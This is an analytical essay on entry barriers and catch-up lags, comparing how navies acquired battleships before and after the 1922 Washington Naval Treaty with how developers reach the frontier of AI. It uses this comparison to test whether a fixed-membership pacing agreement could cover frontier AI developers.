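# Entry barriers and catch-up times in battleship building and frontier AI

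## The battleship treaty of 1922 and the makers of frontier AI

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited the number and size of their battleships. The treaty bound only those five powers. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable artificial intelligence of its day, also comes from a handful of organisations, so an agreement to deliberately slow its development (pacing) could likewise start with a short list of parties. How long such a list includes every important maker depends largely on how hard it is for newcomers to start building battleships or frontier AI.

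### What the five powers agreed

Capital ships were the big armoured gun ships at the core of a navy: battleships, and battlecruisers, which had thinner armour and more speed. The treaty, which His Majesty's Stationery Office printed as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), defined a capital ship more precisely as any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a bore above 8 inches. Displacement is the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. The treaty's "standard" displacement left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. Most capital ships were far above 10,000 tons. The powers kept seventy existing ships, which the treaty listed by name, ranging from four old Italian vessels of 12,600 metric tons to the British *Hood* at 41,200 tons.

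No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. The treaty also capped the total tonnage each navy could have after replacing its old ships.

| Power | Capital ships kept | Their tonnage | Ceiling after replacement | Ceiling in 35,000-ton ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |
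| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 5 |

The United States, Britain and Japan had to sink, break up or convert into targets every other capital ship they had afloat or under construction. Thirteen ships on the American scrapping list were still unfinished. Each power could instead convert two of its condemned hulls into aircraft carriers, which had their own tonnage ceilings. The powers could build as many warships under 10,000 tons as they liked.

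The treaty barred its parties from starting to build capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, calls this pause the "10-year holiday". There were exceptions. Japan wanted to keep the new battleship *Mutsu*, and in the compromise that Naval Gazing describes, the United States could finish two ships that were already over 90% complete, while Britain, which had no battleships under construction, could build two new ones. France and Italy could each start new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931.

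The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, when the five governments deposited their ratifications (the American printing, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, gives the same date). It was to run until at least 31 December 1936, and after that until one of the powers gave two years' notice, which would end the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934. The treaty provided for amendment by mutual agreement and for a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". It also limited what the five powers' shipyards could build for foreign navies, but had no clause allowing a sixth country to join. It is therefore a clear case of a fixed membership list, an agreement that binds named parties and has no ready way to add others.

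### Who makes the leading models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. These models are large neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, an enormous set of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

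Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels this estimate "speculative". It puts Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the following January, at 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many.

Capability is harder to measure than the number of operations. Developers and outside testers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Several groups combine many benchmarks into one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

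In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in frontier AI. Their order depends on the week and the measure used. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first on two major rankings in the first week of November. On one of them, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, it led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by only 60 to 59. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and later that month *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI.

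User votes give yet another ranking. On Arena, people compare anonymous answers and pick the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) summarises Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November, in which Google held the first three places, Meta came fourth, and Fable 5.2 came seventh, with the same score as an Anthropic model from February. IT之家 warns that such votes measure taste rather than ability, and the tie with a nine-month-old model is a fair reason to take the warning seriously. Meta's fourth place still matters, because a list of three names would leave it out.

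The best open-weight models are Chinese, though they trail the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December using an Artificial Analysis scale designed to track them over time. Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model at 337, and Amazon's Ergo was the best American one at 323. That put them roughly three and six months behind, respectively.

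### Two meanings of "entry barrier"

Economists have never agreed on what an entry barrier is. In *Barriers to new competition* (1956), Joe Bain defined it as any advantage that lets established firms keep their prices above the competitive level for years without attracting rivals. He traced such advantages to large-scale production, differences between established products and a newcomer's, and lower costs from other sources. In 1968, George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that a newcomer must bear but firms already in the industry do not.

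The two can lead to different conclusions about the same industry. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) illustrates this with a small model. Every firm must spend a fixed sum before it can sell anything, and it cannot recover the money by leaving the market. After that, production costs nothing. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise.

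Suppose a firm would take in 225 on its own, but two firms would take in only 100 each, because they would split the customers and push the price down. Entry costs each firm 150. The first firm enters and makes a profit of 75. A second firm would pay 150 to take in 100, so it stays out and the first firm keeps its profit. Bain would call this a barrier to entry, but Stigler would not, because both firms face the same entry cost.

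(In symbols, demand is Q = 1 − P, and N newcomers can profitably join the first firm if the entry cost is below 1/(N + 2)². The figures above are the model's, multiplied by 900.)

Stigler's definition also goes wrong in the other direction, by giving a barrier where a newcomer would still enter. If the first firm paid 10 to enter and a newcomer has to pay 60, the definition gives a barrier of 50, yet the newcomer enters anyway because it expects to take in 100. In this model, the newcomer's decision depends on its own cost and expected earnings, not on what the first firm paid.

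American courts have also disagreed about what counts as a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, describe a 1984 ruling that counted the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier, and a 1986 ruling that used Stigler's definition to conclude that the insurance industry had no barriers.

Bain's and Stigler's definitions classify the main costs of building battleships and AI models differently. A plant for heavy guns would have been expensive for a new naval power, but it had been expensive for the established powers too, and the same is true of a data centre full of AI chips. Under Stigler's definition, such costs are not entry barriers. But members of an agreement need to know whether a newcomer will appear, and it matters little to them whether its costs would be higher than theirs were. Bain's approach is therefore more useful here,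 and an entry barrier, for both ships and models, is a cost or obstacle that keeps a newcomer from producing what established producers make.

Time is a better measure of entry barriers in these two industries than prices, which Bain used. Navies did not sell their battleships' services to customers, so they had no prices to compare. AI companies do sell their models' services, but their prices also reflect competition among the leaders. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the November release came amid an industry price war, with Anthropic undercutting OpenAI. McAfee and Mialon propose a separate category, the "antitrust" barrier, for any cost that delays entry, even if everyone in the industry has had to pay it. Little earlier work covers such delays. Both classic definitions of an entry barrier concern the long run, and in 2004 Schmalensee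 found "essentially no systematic empirical analysis of factors that slow entry".

### Degrees of entry, and how to time them

Entry can mean owning, producing or leading, and arguments about it go wrong when they confuse these degrees. Owning is the lowest. A navy could own a battleship by ordering it from a foreign yard. Anyone with 1.56 terabytes of storage, the size Souissi gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro, can download that model and own one only a few months behind the best. Producing means being able to make a battleship or model, as Moonshot can. Leading means being the first to make a better one, as Anthropic was with Fable 5.2. A country or company can reach one degree and never reach the next.

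Lead time runs from the decision to build to a working ship or model. The treaty gives a rough idea of the naval figure. It let a power replace a capital ship twenty years after completion and lay the new keel after seventeen, so the drafters expected construction to take three years. The schedule for the two new British ships also allowed three years, with keels laid in 1922 and completion in 1925. The full lead time was longer because the ships had to be designed and funded before their keels were laid.

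Catch-up lag is the time between a leader reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of 64 days, counted from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score to when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. Raschka also gives 93 days for the same model, but that figure counts to 3 December instead of to the release, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Both counts start from public releases, and a company may have had an equally strong model in private for some time before.

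A lag is also different from a score gap, the distance in points between leader and follower on a single date. On 3 December the gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points. If the leader's score rises steadily, the two measures are linked in a simple way:

score gap = leader's speed × time since the leader stood at the follower's level

At the ECI's rate of 14 points a year, a follower 7 points behind the leader is six months behind. If the leader's pace halves, a six-month lag equals only 3.5 points. The gap in points can therefore shrink while the follower remains just as far behind in time.

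The claim to be tested is that a fixed list of parties worked for battleships but will fail for AI, because AI is quicker to enter. The argument is that battleship building was so slow to enter that a list of five countries could cover nearly everyone who mattered for as long as the treaty ran, whereas AI followers reach the leaders' level within months.

That may well be right, but it compares a lead time with a catch-up lag. The drafters allowed three years for building a hull in countries that already knew how. Moonshot trailed Anthropic by sixty-four days, but it had already released an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's records. Neither figure measures how long a country with no heavy-gun plant, or a company with no data centre, would take starting from nothing.

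## What a country needed to build a battleship

An experienced navy needed about five years to take a battleship from first sketches to service. Britain began sketching what became the *Lion* class around late 1937, ordered two of the ships in February 1939 and expected neither before 1943, according to Naval Gazing. War stopped the work, and the navy never finished them. The five-year lead time depended on the yards, steelworks and gun factories that Britain already had. A newcomer had to build its own or buy from someone who had them.

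### From sketches to sea trials

A board of senior officers first specified the number and size of the guns, the rough armour scheme, the speed and the range. The navy's designers replied with sketches, usually at least a dozen for a dreadnought. (Dreadnoughts were the battleships that followed HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906, with big main guns all of one size.) The board picked a few for more work, then chose one. Designers then calculated weights and stresses and drew everything down to the bunks and bilge pumps. Naval Gazing's *So You Want to Build a Battleship* (2018) adds that navies normally chose a gun only once it was at least in trials, so work on a new gun had to start well before work on the ship.

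Shipyard workers made full-size wooden templates of the hull's parts, cut and bent steel to match, and riveted the pieces together on a slipway, a sloping bed at the water's edge. They laid the keel first, then added the bottom, frames, sides and deck. The hull usually slid into the water without its side armour, engines or turrets. Naval Gazing's *So You Want to Build a Battleship* (2019) explains that a light hull was easier to control at launch and that the slipway cranes could usually lift no more than three to five tons.

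Crews installed the heavy parts at a fitting-out dock, where the biggest cranes could lift 350 tons. They lowered boilers and turbines through openings in the deck and bolted armour to the sides. Cutting the huge gears that linked the turbines to the propeller shafts required special machines, and a shortage of these machines often delayed construction.

Turrets were harder still. Each turret's guns sat on mountings, the machinery that aimed them. A complete turret weighed 450 to 500 tons on the earliest dreadnoughts and 1,700 tons on the American *Iowa* class of the 1940s, so crews had to install it in sections. Because faults were very difficult to correct once the ship was afloat, British makers first assembled each turret ashore in a special pit, got everything working, and then shipped the parts to the dock. Naval Gazing reports that the work in the pit often took 9 to 12 months. The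 ship also needed miles of wiring and pipe, time in dry dock to fit the propellers, and trials at sea.

| Stage | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First sketches to order | a little over a year | *Lion* class, 1937–39 |
| Order to launch | two years | HMS *Vanguard*, as planned in 1939 |
| Assembling turrets ashore, while the hull is under way | 9–12 months | British ships, about 1905–20 |
| Launch to delivery | about a year and a half | HMS *Vanguard*, as planned in 1939 |

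Yards built battleships faster before the First World War, but the ships were smaller. *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex* (Lloyd-Jones and Lewis) cites an Admiralty memorandum of December 1913 that put the construction time for a dreadnought at 27 months in Britain and 36 in Germany.

A turret spent about a year in the gun pit, well within the 27 months of a ship's construction, so turrets need not have delayed a navy building one ship at a time. They limited navies that wanted several ships at once. If each turret occupies a pit for 9 to 12 months, six pits can produce six to eight turrets a year, enough for two ships with three turrets each. In 1912 Rear Admiral Troubridge, chief of the Admiralty's war staff, singled out gun mountings as a limit on British building. He thought the programme he was discussing was impossible unless British yards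 stopped working for foreign navies or Britain took over the ships being built for those navies.

### Two ships with second-hand turrets

A navy could finish a battleship sooner by using turrets already ordered for other ships. Workers laid the keel of HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and launched the hull the following February. The ship began sea trials in October 1906 and was complete in December, 14 months after the keel was laid. The builders saved time partly by taking gun mountings ordered for two other battleships, *Lord Nelson* and *Agamemnon*, which did not join the fleet until 1908. The yard had also done far more work than usual before it formally laid the keel. Naval Gazing writes that Admiral John Fisher, then head of the navy, "essentially cheated" to get the record. The 14-month figure is a poor guide to how quickly Britain could build battleships, since it leaves out the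 early work and the delay to the other two ships.

Britain used this shortcut again in 1939. It wanted more battleships than the *Lion* class could provide, but its pits could handle 16-inch turrets for only about two ships a year. The navy had four 15-inch turrets from the First World War, which it had taken off the battlecruisers *Courageous* and *Glorious* when it turned them into aircraft carriers. It designed a new battleship, HMS *Vanguard*, around these turrets.

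The navy planned to order *Vanguard* in August 1940 and receive it in early 1944, but the yard launched it in late 1944 and completed it in 1946, after the war had ended. Work slowed because the navy changed the design after Japanese aircraft sank the battleship *Prince of Wales*, and because it often needed other ships more urgently. Spare turrets removed the worst bottleneck, but the ship was still slow to build.

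### Slipways and docks

Hulls were the easiest part for a newcomer. Almost any merchant shipyard could build one, according to *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015), a history of Britain's private naval arms makers. Far fewer yards could build or fit the armour, high-powered engines and turrets.

A battleship yard needed deep water and long slipways. Weir (1982), in *The Origins of German Seapower*, describes how two German firms got them. Schichau, whose yard at Elbing had only 2.8 metres of water, applied for battleship orders in 1891 and within a year had acquired a site at Danzig with 8.5 metres. Weser, in Bremen, expanded from 1900 to 1907 to build battleships and nearly went bankrupt. Germany had 23 private shipyards in 1899, and Weir treats six of them as major.

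Slipways were at most a low barrier in Bain's sense, because so many firms could build or buy them. They were not a barrier in Stigler's sense, which is a cost that falls only on newcomers. Old docks could even limit the size of an established navy's ships. Britain kept the *Lion* design to about 40,000 tons, although the Americans had offered a limit of 45,000, because a bigger ship would not have fitted its naval docks.

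### Armour plate

Only about ten firms, in four countries, could make the best armour. A German navy report of 1899, which Weir summarises, named Krupp and Dillingen in Germany, Vickers and Armstrong in Britain, Schneider in France, and Carnegie and Bethlehem in the United States. Midvale joined the American makers later. The report probably missed some firms, since John Brown and Cammell in Sheffield also made armour.

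Germany bought its armour from Britain until 1876 and then mainly from Dillingen. In 1890 the navy invited Krupp, already a giant of the steel industry, to make armour too. Rather than compete, the two firms formed an alliance in 1893, and a year later they perfected a nickel-steel plate that gave the same protection at almost half the weight. Even with its experience of steel, Krupp took four years to get from the invitation to the leading product.

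The navy then tried to find other suppliers. Firms such as Thyssen and Skoda won orders for small plates and rivets, but none could match the alliance in heavy armour. Krupp's German patent on the process ran out in 1898, but the firm obtained an extension. In 1899 it charged the German navy 2,320 marks a ton and offered the same steel to the US Navy for 2,192. The German price was only about 6% higher, and American makers were asking 2,180, so German buyers were not much worse off than others. But some in the US Congress wanted to set the price by law at 1,200 marks, and Congress looked into building a government armour factory. If 1,200 marks was close to a fair price, armour makers on both sides of the Atlantic were earning very large margins.

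The high prices and lack of new rivals fit Bain's definition of an entry barrier. Stigler counted only costs that a newcomer must bear and existing firms did not. By his definition, the armour plant was not a barrier, because Krupp had to pay for one too. The patent was, because a newcomer had to buy a licence or invent another process and Krupp did not, though this is arguable since Krupp had paid for its own research. Once the patent lapsed, there could still be a barrier by Bain's definition, but no longer by Stigler's.

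Patents also protected the British Parsons company, which made the best turbine engines. The German navy looked for a domestic alternative, judged that one inventor's design infringed Parsons' patents, and bought from Parsons. In 1906 it asked Krupp to develop a turbine, but Krupp failed. Parsons still controlled the market in 1911–12.

### Heavy guns and mountings

The historian Clive Trebilcock, cited by Miller, thought that the ability to make a battleship's revolving turret was about as rare before 1914 as the ability to make spacecraft was seventy years later. In Germany, Krupp made all the heavy guns for the new battleships. The US Navy got its guns only from government factories. In Britain, the state arsenal at Woolwich made guns, but private industry, dominated by Armstrong and Vickers, made the large fixed mountings.

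The British government had deliberately created this private capacity. It decided in 1882 to leave fixed mountings to private firms, according to the official history *Factories and Plant* (Hornby, 1958). In 1884 it offered large orders to Vickers, Whitworth and two other steelmakers so that they would install plant for forging the heaviest guns. By the big naval programme of 1889, private firms could supply a large share of the guns. Building this capacity had taken five to seven years in the country with the world's most advanced shipbuilding industry.

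A later newcomer, the Coventry Ordnance Works, had a harder time. Three shipbuilders, John Brown, Cammell Laird and Fairfield, set it up in 1905 to break the hold of Armstrong and Vickers on heavy naval guns. They planned a factory, estimated to cost £200,000, that could arm one battleship a year. The Treasury ruled in 1906 that the Admiralty must let Coventry bid, but Coventry got no Admiralty orders for heavy mountings until 1909. Its directors complained that the lack of orders at home had also prevented an Italian contract.

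By November 1910 government work kept about 90% of the company's machines busy, but the company still lost £187,200 in 1911. Its losses from 1908 to 1911 came to £390,900, almost twice the planned cost of the factory. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis blame the losses on inefficient production. By 1933 the company was out of business.

The established makers' lower costs were a barrier in Bain's sense, and the way the government bought guns created one in Stigler's sense. In the 1880s the government had used large orders to persuade firms to install plant, but Coventry had to build its plant first and then wait four years for a customer. Coventry's owners were rich, experienced shipbuilders in a country at the height of a naval race, and a newcomer elsewhere would usually have had fewer advantages.

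### Workers, designers and money

Warships took far more skilled labour than merchant ships. Miller cites an estimate that the labour for an 8,000-ton cruiser cost about twenty times as much as for a cargo ship of the same size. British firms took on apprentices only once the firms had orders, and apprentices took a long time to become skilled. This was an entry barrier under Bain's definition, since a newcomer without skilled workers could not hire them from a common pool. It was hardly one under Stigler's, since established firms had to train their workers too.

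Germany took about twenty years to build up its own experience of design and construction. Most of its shipbuilders had learned the trade in England or Copenhagen, and after unification in 1871 it still bought most of its ships from Britain. By the early 1890s its own yards were building battleships. Latecomers could save some of the cost by watching others. Weir notes that German officials went to international conferences on testing materials, and that German attachés sent Krupp the results of American armour and gun trials. Latecomers could also hire experienced people, as Coventry did when it made Reginald Bacon, who had helped to design *Dreadnought*, its managing director. A newcomer's design costs could therefore be lower than the pioneers' had been, which is the opposite of a barrier in Stigler's sense, though Bain would still count the years of learning as one.

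Guns and turrets could account for 40% of a warship's cost. Naval Gazing quotes a figure of about £9 million each for the battlecruisers that Britain ordered in 1921 and then cancelled. Britain spent £80.8 million on its whole navy in 1921–22. One ship would have cost about 11% of that, and four nearly half, though the spending would have been spread over several years of construction.

A rich country could afford one battleship fairly easily, but competing for naval leadership cost much more. Between 1906 and 1914 Britain provided £101 million for new warships and Germany £75 million. Under Stigler's definition, this expense was not an entry barrier, because old and new naval powers both had to pay it. It was a high barrier under Bain's, because the special plant was worth its cost only to a country that meant to keep ordering ships.

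### How the building holiday weakened the builders

The treaty paused battleship construction for ten years, and the London treaty of 1930 extended the pause by five years, according to Naval Gazing (2019). The pause took away the orders that had kept these plants in business. Before the Washington talks, British yards had nearly £12 million of warship orders in hand. Six months after the signing they had £721,000, a fall of 94%. Over almost ten years they started only two battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*.

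The treaty was only part of the cause. Britain was deep in debt, and demand for merchant ships had collapsed. Miller also points out that most of the navy's big ships dated from 1915–17, so it would probably not have replaced them before the 1930s even without the treaty. But the cancelled battlecruisers alone would have given several yards and gun factories years of work.

In March 1933 a British government committee listed the private firms that could still supply the navy. It found eleven for hulls and thirteen for engines, but only three for armour, two for guns and one for turret mountings. Vickers-Armstrong, formed when the rivals Vickers and Armstrong merged in the late 1920s, was the only firm that could supply mountings and one of the two that could supply guns. The other gunmaker, Beardmore, had shrunk to a small core.

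The Admiralty had tried to keep the armour plants open. In November 1926, an MP said that Britain had five such plants and that one could make all the armour needed for cruisers until 1931, according to Hansard (1926), the record of debates in Parliament. Eight days later, Hansard records, the navy minister replied that the Admiralty gave every maker a share of its orders, at prices that covered the extra cost of small quantities. The following March, in Hansard (1927), he insisted that it paid only for armour it had ordered. But in the year to March 1929, Hansard (1929) shows, the government paid armour makers £89,997 just to maintain their capacity. This was less than 0.2% of naval spending, a low price for keeping an industry that had taken years to create.

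Britain ran short of industrial capacity and skilled labour when it began to rearm. In 1936 the Admiralty asked Beardmore to double its armour capacity to 9,000 tons, and the Treasury agreed to pay for the new equipment. That year the government's leading industrial adviser told ministers that a shortage of skilled labour was the most serious bottleneck. *Planning and Profits* (2018), the book version of Miller's study, reports that large guns and armour plate were also severe bottlenecks by 1937. Britain still owned a large battle fleet, but it had lost part of its ability to build one and had to pay some of the entry costs again.

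Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, challenges the usual story of decline in Britain's arms industry and finds strengths as well as weaknesses. Britain ordered five battleships of the *King George V* class within twelve months. But the first, begun on 1 January 1937, did not join the fleet until late 1940. That was nearly four years, compared with 27 months in 1913, though some of the difference is explained by the ship's much larger size.

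Britain's gun pits, where turrets were assembled, could supply fewer battleships a year in 1939 than before the First World War. By June 1914 the navy had received 21 of the dreadnoughts approved since 1906, the first of them in 1909, so British industry was arming about four a year. In 1939 it could arm two a year, though their turrets were heavier.

Design seems to have suffered less than manufacturing. The Admiralty was studying larger ships before the treaty limits rose, and a shortage of designers did not delay the *Lion* class. But Britain had fallen behind in at least one specialty. *Vanguard* used American equipment to aim its secondary guns, because the American system measured a target's movement directly while the British one relied on assumptions about it.

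The United States does not seem to have had the same trouble with turrets. Naval Gazing's best guess is that government workshops built them there and could stay open without orders, while Britain's private firms could not afford to keep idle gun pits. American builders may also have followed their plans so exactly that they could skip the trial assembly ashore. Neither explanation rests on good records. If the workshop explanation is right, the holiday did lasting damage in Britain mainly because the country had left turret building to companies that needed steady orders.

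## How new navies acquired battleships, before and after 1922

Brazil had no armour works, gun pits or battleship yards in 1907, but British firms would build a battleship for almost any government that could pay. Brazil's first dreadnought joined its fleet in 1910, before Japan, Italy, France or Russia had one in service. The difficulty of building battleships therefore did little to stop countries from owning them. Fewer countries began building their own, partly because of industrial barriers, but also because of military defeat, treaties and lack of money, which in several cases mattered more.

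### Ten navies catch up with *Dreadnought*

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service on 2 December 1906. The table shows how many months passed before each of ten other countries had a roughly comparable ship. It divides each lag into the time before builders laid the keel and the time from then until the ship entered service.

| Country | First dreadnought | In service | Lag (months) | Wait for keel | Keel to service | Home-built or bought |
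|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | *Nassau* | 1 Oct 1909 | 34 | 8 | 26 | Home-built |
| United States | *Michigan* | 4 Jan 1910 | 37 | 0 | 37 | Home-built |
| Brazil | *Minas Geraes* | 18 Apr 1910 | 41 | 5 | 36 | Bought from Britain |
| Japan | *Kawachi* | 31 Mar 1912 | 64 | 28 | 36 | Home-built |
| Austria-Hungary | *Viribus Unitis* | 5 Dec 1912 | 72 | 44 | 28 | Home-built |
| Italy | *Dante Alighieri* | 15 Jan 1913 | 73 | 30 | 43 | Home-built |
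| Spain | *España* | 23 Oct 1913 | 83 | 36 | 47 | Home-built with British help |
| France | *Courbet* and *Jean Bart* | 19 Nov 1913 | 84 | 45 | 39 | Home-built |
| Argentina | *Rivadavia* | 27 Aug 1914 | 93 | 42 | 51 | Bought from the United States |
| Russia | *Sevastopol* | 30 Nov 1914 | 96 | 30 | 65 | Home-built with foreign help |

(The French keel date is *Courbet*'s. Because of rounding, the two Russian parts add up to 95.)

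These are commissioning dates, except for the Italian ship, which is listed by completion date. Some of the rankings are close enough to depend on which type of date is used. Armstrong handed *Minas Geraes* over to Brazil on 5 January 1910, one day after the US Navy commissioned *Michigan*. *Jean Bart* was complete in September 1913, before *España* entered service. *Rivadavia* was not officially complete until December 1914, which would put Argentina last.

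The ships were also only roughly comparable. *Nassau* had 11-inch guns and piston engines, while *Dreadnought* had 12-inch guns and turbines. *Michigan* could reach 18.5 knots, compared with *Dreadnought*'s 21, and was too slow to operate with later dreadnoughts. Some people therefore count the faster *Delaware*, commissioned in April 1910, as the first American dreadnought. By that count, Armstrong finished Brazil's ship three months before the United States had a dreadnought.

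The median lag was about six years, but the ten countries spent about two-fifths of their combined lag waiting to begin construction. France could clearly build big ships, since it laid down five battleships of an older type in 1907 and 1908, but it did not begin a dreadnought until September 1910. Austria-Hungary's admirals asked for four dreadnoughts in January 1909, but a constitutional crisis delayed approval. The shipyards eventually began two at their own risk, and the Trieste yard finished the first in 28 months, nearly as fast as Germany had built *Nassau*.

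The basic idea was also public, so the followers did not have to discover it. The Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti published the idea of a battleship with only big guns in 1903, after Italy's navy declined to pursue it. American designers started work on their own version in 1904. Italy did not begin one until 1909, when it heard rumours of Austro-Hungarian plans.

Industrial limits did slow Japan. It laid the keel of the battleship *Satsuma* about five months before Britain laid *Dreadnought*'s, and planned to give it twelve 12-inch guns. But 12-inch guns were so scarce that the ship got only four, with smaller guns in place of the rest. The later *Kawachi* did carry twelve, but they were of two different lengths, which made them harder to aim together at long range. Money was also short after Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05, so gunmaking does not explain the whole 64-month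 lag.

Britain kept improving its battleships while the others caught up. HMS *Orion*, the first of the "super-dreadnoughts", entered service in January 1912. It had 13.5-inch guns, was about a quarter heavier than *Dreadnought*, and could fire twice the weight of shell at once. Seven of the ten countries got their first dreadnought after *Orion* entered service. Some of their ships were much better than *Dreadnought*, but the Russian ones were already outclassed when they entered service.

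### A battleship for anyone who could pay

Brazil's government authorised £4.2 million for new warships in 1905, when coffee and rubber revenues were high. In July 1906 it signed a contract with Armstrong for three small battleships. *Dreadnought* made them obsolete before they were finished, so Brazil cancelled them and spent the money on larger ships. The navy approved a new design on 20 February 1907. Armstrong laid down the first ship in April and delivered it in January 1910, despite a five-month strike.

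That is less than three years from design to delivery, for a country that had never built a battleship. *Minas Geraes* was probably the most powerful battleship in the world at the time, with twelve 12-inch guns to *Dreadnought*'s ten. Brazil kept the ship and a second one that Vickers delivered later in 1910. The order had seemed so unlikely that many newspapers in Europe and the United States guessed Brazil was buying for another country, perhaps Britain or Japan.

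Sellers had good reasons to help new navies. Much of the British Admiralty favoured exports to countries that were unlikely to become enemies, because foreign orders enlarged Britain's shipbuilding industry at almost no cost to the government. When Argentina decided to respond to Brazil's dreadnoughts by buying its own, fifteen shipyards in five countries made offers. The American government lobbied hard, and Fore River, a Massachusetts yard, won with the lowest bid.

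Argentina learned a lot from the bidding itself. Its officials twice rejected all the offers and put the best features of the rejected designs into the next specification. The shipbuilders were furious, since designing a battleship was expensive and they thought Argentina was giving away their trade secrets. A British naval architect complained that the process had educated foreign builders as well as the Argentine government. He said this after British firms had lost the contract, but the leak he described is plausible because every bidder in the later rounds could see from the specification what its rivals had proposed.

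A navy could also buy a ship already under construction. Brazil's third dreadnought, *Rio de Janeiro*, was redesigned so often that Armstrong laid its keel four times. By mid-1912 its 12-inch guns were smaller than the 14-inch guns on battleships other countries were building. Then Brazil's coffee and rubber earnings fell and foreign loans became harder to get. Russia, Italy, Greece and the Ottoman Empire all showed interest in the unfinished ship. The Ottomans, with a loan from a French banker, bought it in December 1913 for £1.2 million and agreed to pay another £2.34 million to finish it. The total was about a third more than Brazil's original contract price.

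### What the buyer still depended on

The Ottomans never received the ship. Britain took it over on 3 August 1914, the day before entering the First World War, along with *Reşadiye*, a dreadnought that Vickers had built for the Ottomans. The takeover caused great anger in the Ottoman Empire. Germany gave the Ottoman navy two German warships that were trapped in Ottoman waters, with their crews still aboard. Both acts helped bring the empire into the war on Germany's side.

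Chile fared better. Britain needed Chilean nitrates to make explosives, so it bought Chile's two unfinished dreadnoughts instead of seizing them. One fought for Britain as HMS *Canada*, and Chile bought it back in 1920. Britain completed the other as an aircraft carrier and kept it.

Greece had ordered a battleship's hull from Germany and its main guns from the United States. Work on the hull stopped when war broke out, and the guns ended up on British ships. Brazil had ordered another battleship from Armstrong in May 1914, but the contract was cancelled a year later. Of the battleships then on order in foreign yards, only Argentina's two reached their buyers during the war. They were in American yards, and the United States was still neutral.

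Building at home did not remove this dependence if the parts came from abroad. Spain's third dreadnought, *Jaime I*, took nine years from keel laying to completion because Britain did not deliver essential material, above all the guns. Spain had authorised three more battleships in 1913 but never built them because it relied on Britain for materials and expertise. A war involving the foreign supplier could therefore halt construction in Spain about as effectively as it halted a Chilean order.

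Maintenance was a less visible problem. Argentina and Chile agreed in 1902 to disarm some of their older ships, but Argentina had no crane that could lift the turrets out of its cruisers, so the main guns stayed aboard. Sailors on both of Brazil's new dreadnoughts mutinied against flogging in November 1910, and afterwards the navy removed essential parts of the guns. By 1912 an agent for Armstrong, the builder, had found rust on the turrets and boilers and estimated that repairs would cost about £700,000. The agent had an interest in a high estimate, but British diplomats also thought the ships were useless to Brazil in that state.

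Countries that bought battleships abroad often returned to foreign yards for major work. Argentina sent its two dreadnoughts to the United States for modernisation in the 1920s, and Chile had *Almirante Latorre*, the former *Canada*, modernised in Britain from 1929 to 1931. A purchased battleship could serve for decades, but an owner without heavy industry needed a friendly supplier for much of that time.

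### Japan goes from buying to building

Japan used foreign orders to learn how to build battleships. It bought its modern battleships from Britain in the 1890s and early 1900s, then began building them in its own yards, starting with *Satsuma*. But new British battlecruisers soon outclassed the large ships Japan was building, and in November 1910 it ordered one more ship from Vickers in Britain, the battlecruiser *Kongo*.

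Vickers laid the keel of *Kongo* at Barrow-in-Furness in January 1911 and delivered the ship in August 1913. She was the first capital ship in any navy to have 14-inch guns. Japan also got the drawings and sent engineers and workers to Barrow to see how Vickers built the ship. It had already arranged help with heavy guns in 1907, when Armstrong and Vickers became partners in a new Japanese company, Japan Steel Works.

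Japanese yards built three more ships to the same basic design:

| Ship | Builder | Keel laid | In service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kongo* | Vickers, Barrow | Jan 1911 | Aug 1913 | 31 |
| *Hiei* | Navy yard, Yokosuka | Nov 1911 | Aug 1914 | 33 |
| *Haruna* | Kawasaki, Kobe | Mar 1912 | Apr 1915 | 37 |
| *Kirishima* | Mitsubishi, Nagasaki | Mar 1912 | Apr 1915 | 37 |

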